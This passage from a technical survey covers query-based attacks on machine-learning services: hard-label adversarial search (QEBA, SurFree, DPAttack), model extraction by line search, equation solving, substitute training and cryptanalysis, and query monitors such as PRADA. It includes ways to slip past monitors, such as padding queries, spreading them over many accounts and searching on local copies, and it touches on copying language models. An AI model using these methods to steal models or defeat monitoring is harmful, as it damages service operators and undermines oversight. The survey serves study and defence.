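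Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace the main ideas behind these attacks to earlier work, from 1997 onwards, on removing invisible watermarks from pictures by repeatedly querying the watermark detector. That work already used bisection, smaller search spaces and estimates of the boundary's normal. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJump very similar to a watermark attack from 2006.

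### Searching a smaller space

HopSkipJump spends most of its queries on estimating the normal, and in a real picture the estimate is poor. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, calculate how poor. If the B directions are perpendicular to each other and δ is very small, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

c·√(B/m)

where m is the number of values in the picture and c is a constant, about 0.8 for large m. For 100 queries on a 224-by-224 colour picture, m is 150,528 and the cosine is about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of almost 89 degrees.

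Most of this error comes from the size of the space rather than the missing scores. An attacker who could measure the exact slope along the same 100 directions would still get a cosine of only √(B/m), or 0.026. Losing the magnitudes reduces the cosine by about a fifth, which roughly 57% more queries would make up for. The remedies therefore resemble those for attacks with scores.

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's procedure but draws its directions from a smaller space of n dimensions. The expected cosine becomes c·ρ·√(B/n), where ρ is the proportion of the gradient's length that lies in the smaller space. A random space gives no improvement, because ρ is then about √(n/m), which cancels the gain from the smaller n. Li and colleagues therefore chose spaces in which gradients tend to lie. One contains coarse patterns of 56 by 56 pixels enlarged to the size of the full image, and another contains smooth,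 low-frequency waves. A third uses the main patterns in the gradients of five other networks, computed on 280,000 images.

Each space has 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the original, and ρ was about 0.5. The paper gives the improved cosine as about 0.06, but its own formula yields about 0.04, so the cosine doubles rather than triples.

The experiments used 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, each with a starting picture and a picture to imitate. Within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump brought 16% of the pictures to within an L2 distance of about 12, while the three versions of QEBA brought 36% to 42% within that distance. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 84% for HopSkipJump and 96% to 98% for QEBA. The third space did no better than the other two, despite requiring extra models and images.

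Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, with one pair of pictures each. On Face++ they started from a photograph of a man and altered it to look more like one of a woman, while the service continued to identify it as the man. HopSkipJump's pictures still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries, whereas QEBA's changes were smaller and smoother.

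These tests showed that rounding distorts the queries. Uploaded pictures normally store each colour value in steps of 1/255, but HopSkipJump's default δ changes a typical value by less than a millionth. Li and colleagues rounded the pictures themselves and computed the estimate from the changes that remained after rounding. Query counts from research models, which accept unrounded numbers, may therefore underestimate how many queries an attack on a real service needs.

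### Using only the boundary's geometry

SurFree uses no queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. Maho and colleagues noticed that the distance to the original doesn't shrink while HopSkipJump and QEBA query the model for this estimate, and that these queries use up much of a small budget.

Their method works in the plane defined by the original picture, the current boundary point and one random direction perpendicular to the line between them. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on that line nearest the original lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point, so the attacker only has to search along that circle. Turning by an angle θ, as seen from the original, reduces the distance from d to d·cos θ. The label stays wrong up to the nearest point and is correct beyond it, so bisection finds the best angle.

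In the worked example, the original is at (−10, 0) and the current point is at (0, 0). The best turn is 18.4 degrees, which leads to (−1, −3), at a distance of 10·cos 18.4° = 9.49 from the original. This is the nearest point on the boundary, because a picture with two numbers has only one plane. In a real picture, each plane offers a small improvement at best, so SurFree works through many random directions. For each direction, it tries a few angles on either side and moves on if none gives a wrong label.

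Maho and colleagues compared four attacks on a ResNet-18 with 350 pictures, giving all of them the same starting points. GeoDA is another attack that estimates the normal in a low-frequency space. The figures are the percentages of pictures that each attack brought within an L2 distance of 10:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
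| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

SurFree lost its lead at larger query budgets. QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 queries the average distance was 2.1 for QEBA and 2.7 for SurFree. Estimating the normal eventually gives better results, but an attacker limited to a few hundred queries does better without it.

HopSkipJump performed worse here than in the paper that introduced it, where half of the pictures were within a distance of 9.8 after 1,000 queries. The networks and starting points differed, which may explain some of the gap.

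### A low-cost attack from January 2026

The attacks described so far mostly try to minimize the L2 distance. Under an L∞ limit, the most effective perturbations tend to change every pixel value by the full permitted amount, so the attacker only has to choose the sign of each change. An earlier attack, RayS, searches over these signs directly. It starts with all plus signs and flips those in half of the picture, then in quarters and smaller pieces, keeping a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Checking a flip can require a full bisection.

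*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of those bisections by testing two flips at the same distance from the original. If only one produces a wrong label, that one has the closer boundary, and the attack doesn't need to measure the exact distance to it. If both do, the attack compares them again at shorter distances. One version uses the median of typical boundary distances to set the test distance, because a single comparison there is most likely to separate the two.

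*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which makes two further changes. The first is a better starting pattern. Without using any queries, the attack generates noise that is strongest in the frequencies where the original picture varies most, and takes the sign of each number in that noise. On a ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.339 along ADBA's starting pattern and 0.069 along DPAttack's, so DPAttack has little distance left to cover when the limit is 0.05.

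The second change is that DPAttack flips the signs of whole patches, or groups of patches. The starting pattern consists of patches that each have a single sign, and the fixed pieces that RayS and ADBA use cut across them. Flipping whole patches reduces the number of units from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000, depending on the patch size. The version in the tables below also uses about 15 queries to choose that size.

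Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50 and an L∞ limit of 0.05:

| Query cap | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's query averages count only successful attacks, so a method that fails on hard pictures gets a misleadingly low average. With the cap of 5,000 queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack succeeded on every picture, so their averages are comparable. RayS needed 522 queries on average (median 263), ADBA 249 (median 102) and DPAttack 180 (median 39). At the price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries used earlier, DPAttack's average comes to about 43 cents per picture.

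Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 under the same limit. The two experiments used different pictures, but they suggest that hiding the scores now multiplies the number of queries by a small factor for untargeted attacks with this limit. The factor of more than 200 in the 2018 results came from targeted attacks, which DPAttack's results do not cover.

The HopSkipJump column may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues reported a median L∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so at least half of their pictures were well within 0.05, but Liu and colleagues report only 21%. Perhaps they ran HopSkipJump with unsuitable settings. The comparison with ADBA, which performed far better in the same tests, is more informative.

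A larger model took more queries to fool. Liu and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP, which matches pictures with text descriptions, on photographs of objects in unusual settings. With a cap of 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of the pictures and ADBA on 7.5%. DPAttack reached 100% only with a cap of 40,000. At that cap, it used a median of 103 queries and an average of 1,555, so a minority of difficult pictures accounted for most of the queries.

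The tests on four commercial image-labelling services used ImageNet pictures, again with an L∞ limit of 0.05:

| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: average queries | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

Twenty queries cost about five cents at the price above and give an operator few chances to flag the attacker. About 15 of them go into choosing the patch size, which leaves few for further search, so the attack's success on these services came mostly from its starting pattern. The goal was also easy, since changing the top label to a near-synonym counts as a success. The label-only attack in Guo and colleagues' test of Google's service had to remove all three top labels, and it succeeded far less often.

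Adversarial training greatly reduced DPAttack's success rate but had little effect on the ranking of the attacks. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet pictures against an adversarially trained network, compared with 45% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rates were 21%, 20% and 20.5%, respectively. With 200 pictures, one percentage point is two pictures, so these results don't establish that DPAttack is better against such models.

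### What the convergence guarantees assume

Several of these papers prove theorems about their attacks, but the theorems cover easier problems than the attacks have to solve. HopSkipJump's convergence theorem assumes that the attacker can see the true gradient, that there are only two classes, and that the score S is smooth, with a gradient that never vanishes on the boundary. It also requires the step length in round t to be the current distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The actual attack divides by √t, so q is 1/2, just outside that range.

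Even under these assumptions, the attack converges only to a stationary point, where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This need not be the nearest point on the boundary. Brendel and colleagues saw this in practice when ten runs of the Boundary Attack on the same picture ended at two distinct solutions, although both were about equally far from the original. Chen and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that HopSkipJump's average estimate from labels approaches the true normal as δ shrinks to zero, provided the picture lies exactly on the boundary. They do not combine the two theorems into a guarantee for the attack as it runs.

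If the boundary is perfectly flat, SurFree reaches the nearest point on it after working through every perpendicular direction. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,527 such directions. If the boundary is smooth and convex, SurFree reaches a local minimum after repeated passes. Maho and colleagues tested the flatness assumption on handwritten digits by adding a correction for curvature. The correction used more queries than it saved, so treating the boundary as flat seems good enough for fast early progress.

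Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who tries enough random sign patterns will find one that points roughly along the gradient. This guarantee is weak. In their own example, a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, the attacker needs about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of finding one that has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient.

According to a second theorem, DPAttack's starting pattern agrees with the signs of the gradient more often than chance if the model is most sensitive to the frequencies in which pictures vary most. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between sensitivity and variation across frequencies. For brightness, the picture component to which models react most strongly, it was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The starting pattern still worked well on ResNet-50, where the correlation was above 0.9 for the two colour components.

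A third theorem compares the number of queries needed when flipping patches and when flipping fixed pieces, assuming that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks. In convolutional networks, however, the paper reports that the steepest 2% of the gradient changes sign at almost every pixel, so most blocks are a single pixel. The theorem's query count for DPAttack depends on how many patches touch each block. That number is always one for a one-pixel block, so measuring a value close to one is weak support for the theory.

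These theorems concern how accurately an attack estimates the gradient, but an attack can succeed with a poor estimate. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks with access to the model's scores, in which getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient components was enough to fool classifiers on more than 70% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

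## Learning the model instead of one weak point

Each attack described so far produces one altered picture, and the attacker has to start the search again to alter another. In *model extraction*, the attacker instead uses the model's answers to learn its whole decision boundary and build a copy, f̂. The copy has to satisfy f̂(x) = f(x) for nearly every input x, whereas a search near one picture needs only a single x′ with a wrong label. Once the attacker has the copy, they can run later attacks on it with full access and without querying the original model again.

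The number of queries needed to copy a model varies enormously. A few dozen may be enough for a simple model that returns scores, while the latest method for recovering a small deep network from labels alone needs billions.

### Line searches on a linear filter

Lowd and Meek did not set out to copy the filter, only to find a passing message close to the attacker's ideal message m. They measure closeness by cost. Changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, so a message x costs

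cost(x) = sum of cᵢ·|xᵢ − mᵢ|

The message's cost may be at most k times the lowest cost of any message that passes. The number of queries must be at most polynomial in the number of features and the number of digits in the filter's weights and the two starting messages, which rules out trying every combination.

If the features can take any value, the attacker can bring k as close to 1 as they like. Suppose a filter blocks a message whenever a + 4b − 2c is greater than 10. The attacker doesn't know this rule, only that the filter blocks (6, 2, 0) and passes (0, 1, 1).

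1. Turn the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time. Setting a to 0 gives (0, 2, 0), which passes, so a has a positive weight. The attacker calls this weight 1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same number changes no verdict.
2. Bisect on a. The verdict changes at a = 2.
3. Go back by 1, to (1, 2, 0). This message is one point short of the threshold.
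4. Change each of the other features alone until the verdict flips. Raising b by 0.25 is enough, so its weight is 1/0.25 = 4. Lowering c by 0.5 is enough, so its weight is −1/0.5 = −2.

Each search in the last step doubles the change until the verdict flips and then bisects, so it needs few queries even for very large or very small weights.

The attacker can use the weights to find the lowest-cost disguise. If m is (6, 2, 0), its score of 14 has to fall by 4. The attacker can lower a by 4, lower b by 1 or raise c by 2. If b costs 5 per unit and the others cost 1, these options cost 4, 5 and 2, so the attacker raises c. No mixture of changes costs less here than changing only the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to cost.

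Line searches don't work on words because a word is either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the other words can bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is hard. If all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Starting from a passing message, the attacker undoes changes one by one, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one such replacement would still work.

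Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could change any of 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words on the first filter, and took 119,000 queries and changed 10 words on the second. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and none changed over 50% more. These figures leave out the 16.3% of runs on the first filter and 27.6% on the second in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict.

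The theory assumes that the filter is linear and always classifies the same message the same way. It also assumes that the attacker knows the filter's features, can build a message with any combination of them, and knows how much each change reduces the message's value to the attacker. Lowd and Meek left noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Polynomially many queries are again enough to find an undetected input that is nearly as close as possible to the one the attacker wants to use, and the attacker doesn't have to learn the whole boundary. A linear filter's whole boundary takes few queries to learn because it consists of one weight per feature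 and a threshold.

### Solving for the weights with scores

Scores make this kind of copying much cheaper. A logistic model adds up weighted features, as a linear filter does, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w is the list of weights and β is a constant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that an attacker can reverse the last step, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Every answer is therefore a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine it exactly. With two features, three queries are enough:

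| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives β = 0.5. The second gives a first weight of 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the third gives a second weight of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not determine the second weight, because the second feature is 0 in all three. Points chosen at random almost always work.

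Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would barely protect this model. The attacker would still get weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. Rounding hinders the attack more near 0 and 1, where a probability of 0.999 becomes 1.00 and the equation has no finite solution.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted several two-class models, each trained on a different data set, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had used for training. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. Extracting one that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

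Neural networks with scores give equations too, but the equations are not linear, and the attacker has to fit the weights by optimisation. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters:

| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
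| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Copying a model saves queries when the attacker can use the copy many times. An earlier attack could reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person, or more than 800,000 for all 40 people in the data set. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model with 41,216 queries, about as many as the earlier attack needed for two people, and then reconstructed all 40 faces offline.

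An attacker cannot set up the equations when a service returns only labels. Tramèr and colleagues adapted Lowd and Meek's method to this case and produced copies that agreed with several types of model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with equation solving.

### Training a substitute

An attacker who doesn't know what type of model they face can train a substitute model on its answers. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues described how to do this with few queries in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. The attacker chooses a network suited to the task, such as an image network for pictures, and then proceeds as follows:

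1. Collect a small set of inputs and query the target for their labels.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each input, compute the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and create a new input a fixed step away in that direction.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new inputs, add them to the set and train again.

After several rounds, the attacker uses full access to the substitute to make adversarial examples, then sends them to the target. Each example takes a single query, so there is no search around it for a monitor to detect.

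The third step uses the substitute's own gradient, so it needs no queries. It concentrates the new inputs where the substitute's answer is changing, because labels from deep inside a class would give little information about where the class ends. The aim is a copy whose boundary resembles the target's, even if the copy is not especially accurate.

The set doubles in every round, so ρ rounds starting from n inputs take n·2^ρ queries. With 100 inputs, six rounds take 6,400 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by adding only κ randomly selected inputs per round after the first σ rounds, which takes n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ) queries. If the attacker stops doubling after three rounds and adds 400 inputs in each remaining round, six rounds take 2,000 queries.

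According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), Papernot and colleagues reported that transfer attacks on hosted classifiers had success rates of 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. These results are for the models hosted at the time. They also measure something different from the agreement figures above, since a substitute can agree with its target on ordinary inputs and still make different mistakes on altered ones.

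### Recovering a deep network from labels

Cryptographers have the stricter aim of recovering the network's actual weights. They study networks made of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is a linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its decision boundary is flat except where a neuron switches, which is the only place it can bend.

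An attacker can find these bends from labels alone. For example, suppose a network with inputs a and b outputs "dog" when b is greater than max(0, a − 1). Its decision boundary follows b = 0 until a reaches 1, then rises along b = a − 1. The bend at (1, 0) lies on the line a = 1, where the neuron that computes max(0, a − 1) switches between off and on. If the attacker finds a second bend caused by the same neuron elsewhere on that line, the two points determine the line and therefore the neuron's weights, up to scale. The attacker still has to find out on which side of the line the neuron is active, a problem called sign recovery. After recovering one layer, the attacker can account for its effect and recover the next layer in the same way.

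*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first such attack that uses only labels. It guessed the signs by trying all combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack handled only two-class models with at most four neurons in their hidden layers. On a layer of 256 neurons, the guessing alone would take 2²⁵⁶ steps.

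Carlini and colleagues replaced the guessing with a label-only method that they say needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial running time. They reported using it to extract 935,370 parameters from a network trained on CIFAR-10. That is close to the roughly 1.2 million parameters that *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) recovered using a network's full numerical outputs.

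Two later papers weaken the claim considerably. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) studied neurons that are on for almost every input. Such a neuron rarely bends the decision boundary, so the attacker can't find it, but its weights still affect every later layer. Carlini and colleagues had considered these neurons rare. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks and found that the neurons most rarely on or most rarely off in each layer switched exponentially less often as depth increased. Catching them switching therefore takes exponentially more queries, so the attack is not always polynomial. Ito and colleagues instead infer the missing weights from bends caused by the next layer.

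*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that the sign recovery of Carlini and colleagues used the internal states of the trained networks, which a real attacker can't see. A later version of that work used only queries, but it ran on an artificial network with specially structured weights.

Ito and colleagues recover the signs from bends the attacker has already collected. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the tilt of the boundary, so the tilt lines up with those weights, in the same or the opposite direction, more strongly than on the off side. In a test with 50 bends per neuron and no measurement errors, this method found 506 of 510 signs, compared with 337 for the earlier method.

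This let them carry out what they believe is the first extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. The networks had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and fewer than 15,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this doesn't show how well the copies do on real pictures.

The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and about 106 billion for each six-layer network. At the price and request limit used earlier, attacking a four-layer network would cost $13 million and take more than five years. Nearly all the queries go into collecting bends. Each bend takes about 265,000 queries, partly because the attacker has to measure the boundary's tilt on both sides of the bend in all 784 input directions.

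The attack also requires a fully connected network that computes with high precision and accepts any numbers as input, and the attacker must know the number of layers and neurons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the last requirement in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* by guessing the size of each layer and checking the recovered weights for signs of a wrong guess, but their method needs the network's raw outputs. Exact recovery from labels is therefore far from threatening a commercial image classifier, and an attacker who only wants a useful copy would do better to train a substitute.

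### Queries that need not resemble each other

A monitor that looks for near-duplicate queries is well suited to detecting searches around one picture. It would probably also detect the line searches of Lowd and Meek and the tiny steps around each bend, although no test of this is available. Equation solving is much harder for it to detect because the queries can be random points, far apart from each other. None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them in any order or divide them among several accounts. An attacker can also train a substitute on the target model's answers to ordinary photographs, each sent once. Users can copy a language model similarly, by training another model on its answers.

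*PRADA* (2018) examines the distances between an account's queries as a group. It assumes that the distances between harmless queries roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score close to 1 for a normal distribution and a lower score for others, and flags the account if the score falls below a threshold.

Papernot's method tends to fail this test because its queries mix original and synthetic pictures. If the original pictures are around 10 apart and each synthetic picture is 1 away from the picture it came from, the distances form two peaks instead of one. A harmless customer who uploads video frames and unrelated photographs might also produce two peaks. *PRADA* acknowledges that the shape of normal traffic depends on the service and that detection works less well if the operator misjudges that shape.

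An attacker who knows about the test can hide the pattern by adding queries that don't help copy the model. *PRADA* estimates that the attacker must add 3 to 10 times as many queries as the original attack used, and treats this estimate as a lower bound. For example, an attack on a traffic-sign classifier with 6,680 queries needed 41,160 more to avoid detection. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that raises the bill from $16 to $115, which would deter few attackers.

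Later attacks passed PRADA's test without being designed to. *ES Attack* (2020) trains a substitute entirely on synthetic pictures, and PRADA flagged none of its first 300,000 queries to a digit classifier. The paper attributes this to the small distances between the pictures, which the attack generates from normally distributed noise. It also reports that PRADA is too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to copying with natural images, such as when an attacker queries a digit classifier with pictures of clothing.

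The results may be biased, since one paper was promoting an attack and the other a rival defence, but they fit PRADA's design. PRADA flags an unusual mixture of distances between queries, which an attacker who takes all the queries from one source may never produce.

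## Why judging a sequence of queries differs from judging one input

PRADA compares the distances between an account's queries, so it needs more than one query. Most attempts to detect adversarial examples have examined one input at a time. The two kinds of detector have different aims, and a proof that one is hard to build does not show that the other is.

A *single-input detector* is a function D(x) that returns 1 if it flags the input x and 0 if it doesn't. Its verdict on x is the same no matter who sends x or what arrived before it. A stateful detector also uses the history h. Its verdict on query number t is

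D(xₜ; h), with h = (x₁, y₁, a₁), …, (xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where xᵢ is an earlier input, yᵢ is the model's answer to it, and aᵢ is the account that sent it. Many monitors use only part of this history. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, give a typical rule, which flags xₜ if its similarity to any stored input exceeds a threshold. A match of this kind is a *collision*. The rule ignores both answers and accounts.

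An operator uses D(x) to find out whether someone has manipulated x, and D(xₜ; h) to find out whether xₜ belongs to a search. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* divides the work on sequences into two tasks. The operator has to decide whether a sequence contains an attack and then pick out the attack queries, without knowing what share of the traffic they make up.

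Take the grey picture of four pixels from earlier, and suppose that it shows a cat and that these six queries arrive:

| Query | Pixel values | Label | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40 | cat | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40 | cat | 0.699 |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40 | cat | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.21, 0.80, 0.40 | cat | 0.702 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.19, 0.80, 0.40 | cat | 0.698 |
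| 6 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.80, 0.40 | cat | 0.697 |

The model labels all six pictures correctly, so none is an adversarial example, and a perfect single-input detector would pass them all. Together, however, the queries are clearly a search. Queries 2 to 5 measure the effect of two pixels, and query 6 combines the two changes that lowered the cat score. No two of the pictures are more than 0.023 apart in L2 distance.

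The first query in an attack can be an unaltered photograph that an honest customer might also send. A detector that examines only that photograph must give the same result for both senders, so no improvement to it would reveal that the query starts an attack. A series of nearly identical queries doesn't prove an attack either, because a fixed security camera also sends nearly identical pictures.

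### Tramèr's reduction

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten proposed single-input detectors and concluded that adversarial examples do not inherently have the properties thought to distinguish them from natural images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to expect such failures. He proves that a sufficiently good detector could be turned into a classifier that resists adversarial examples, which researchers have tried for years to build with limited success.

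Tramèr's detector either outputs a class or rejects the input. It is *robust* for a picture x at distance ε if it outputs the correct class for x and, for every other input within ε of x, either outputs the correct class or rejects. Requiring the correct class for x rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier can't reject inputs, so to be robust at a given distance it must output the correct class for every input within that distance.

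Given a detector that is robust at distance ε, the following procedure is a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For an input x̂:

1. Run the detector. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class it names for that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker made x̂ by changing x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and within that distance the detector never outputs a wrong class.

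A one-pixel picture shows why the distance halves. Suppose the original value is 0.50 and ε is 0.10. The detector labels values from 0.46 to 0.54 "cat", rejects everything else between 0.40 and 0.60, and labels values just above 0.60 "dog". If the attacker submits 0.55, the classifier searches from 0.50 to 0.60 and can find only "cat". If the attacker submits 0.57, the classifier searches from 0.52 to 0.62 and may find "dog". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

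Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject some unaltered pictures. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

The computing time seriously limits what the theorem shows. On a real picture, step 2 means searching a space of hundreds of thousands of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, which is intractable in general. Nobody could run the resulting classifier, so a practical detector might still be easier to build than a practical classifier. Tramèr answers that the construction needs no additional training data, and that the evidence so far suggests robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. Nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it compute for longer on each input. This argument depends on what researchers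 currently know how to do, so his result is more useful for checking claims than for ruling detectors out.

He checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly kept 75% accuracy under an L2 limit of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under a limit of 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector. Results for certified defences, whose accuracy is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely. The best classifier he cites reached 39% on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 4/255, and a detector reached 37% under a limit of 8/255.

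### What changes when the detector has a memory

Tramèr notes that his theorems extend easily to detectors that use randomness. The proof does not work for stateful detectors, which have memory, because it needs the detector's decision on each input to stay the same throughout step 2. That step tries many inputs close to one another, which is the pattern a stateful detector is designed to detect. After a few trials, the detector would start to flag the whole neighbourhood, including the original picture, and the classifier would have nothing to return.

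Fixing the history h turns D(xₜ; h) back into a function of one input. The theorem then applies, but has no interesting consequence. With an empty history, the detector accepts any first query, even a finished adversarial example, so it isn't robust in Tramèr's sense. The operator of a stateful detector claims only to detect the search for adversarial examples, not to recognise the examples themselves. The theorem neither rules this out nor shows that it is possible.

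Judging sequences has its own limit, which Khilar (2026) derives in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* for monitors that look for attacks week by week. Suppose that in a share π of attack-free weeks, some group of harmless users sends queries with the same statistical distribution as an attack. A monitor that catches a share β of attacks must flag these users equally often, so it raises a false alarm in at least πβ of the attack-free weeks. An operator who tolerates false alarms in a share α of those weeks therefore can't catch more than α/π of the attacks. If α is 1% and π is 5%, the monitor catches at most 20%. Khilar studies the copying of language models, but the reasoning holds for any attack that resembles ordinary use. A search around one picture usually doesn't resemble ordinary use, which is the main reason to expect monitoring to work better against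 such searches.

### Searches that never reach the monitor

Chen, Carlini and Wagner concede that monitoring queries can't, by definition, catch transfer attacks. It also can't catch a search run on a leaked or extracted copy of the model, because the thousands of similar inputs never leave the attacker's machine.

An attacker can also run much of the search on a local substitute model. Chen and colleagues tried such an attack, and it set off 82 detections on average, compared with 288 for the Boundary Attack. But it succeeded on only 14% of the pictures, even though any wrong label counted as success. The Boundary Attack had to force a chosen label, and it did so every time.

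A monitor that stores each account's queries separately can miss a search that the attacker spreads over many accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each query with those of all users. Khilar tested the effect of spreading queries in real chat traffic, using simulated campaigns that each copied a language model through 50 accounts. In development tests, monitors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. In a final test on later, held-out weeks, a monitor that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of campaign-free weeks. But the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts observed, a far larger share than they would at a large provider. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector fit for deployment.

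A shared store of queries doesn't help if the attacker splits the search among several services that run the same model, unless their operators pool their records. According to Khilar, a joint US government advisory from 2026 describes extraction campaigns that automatically switch to other access routes.

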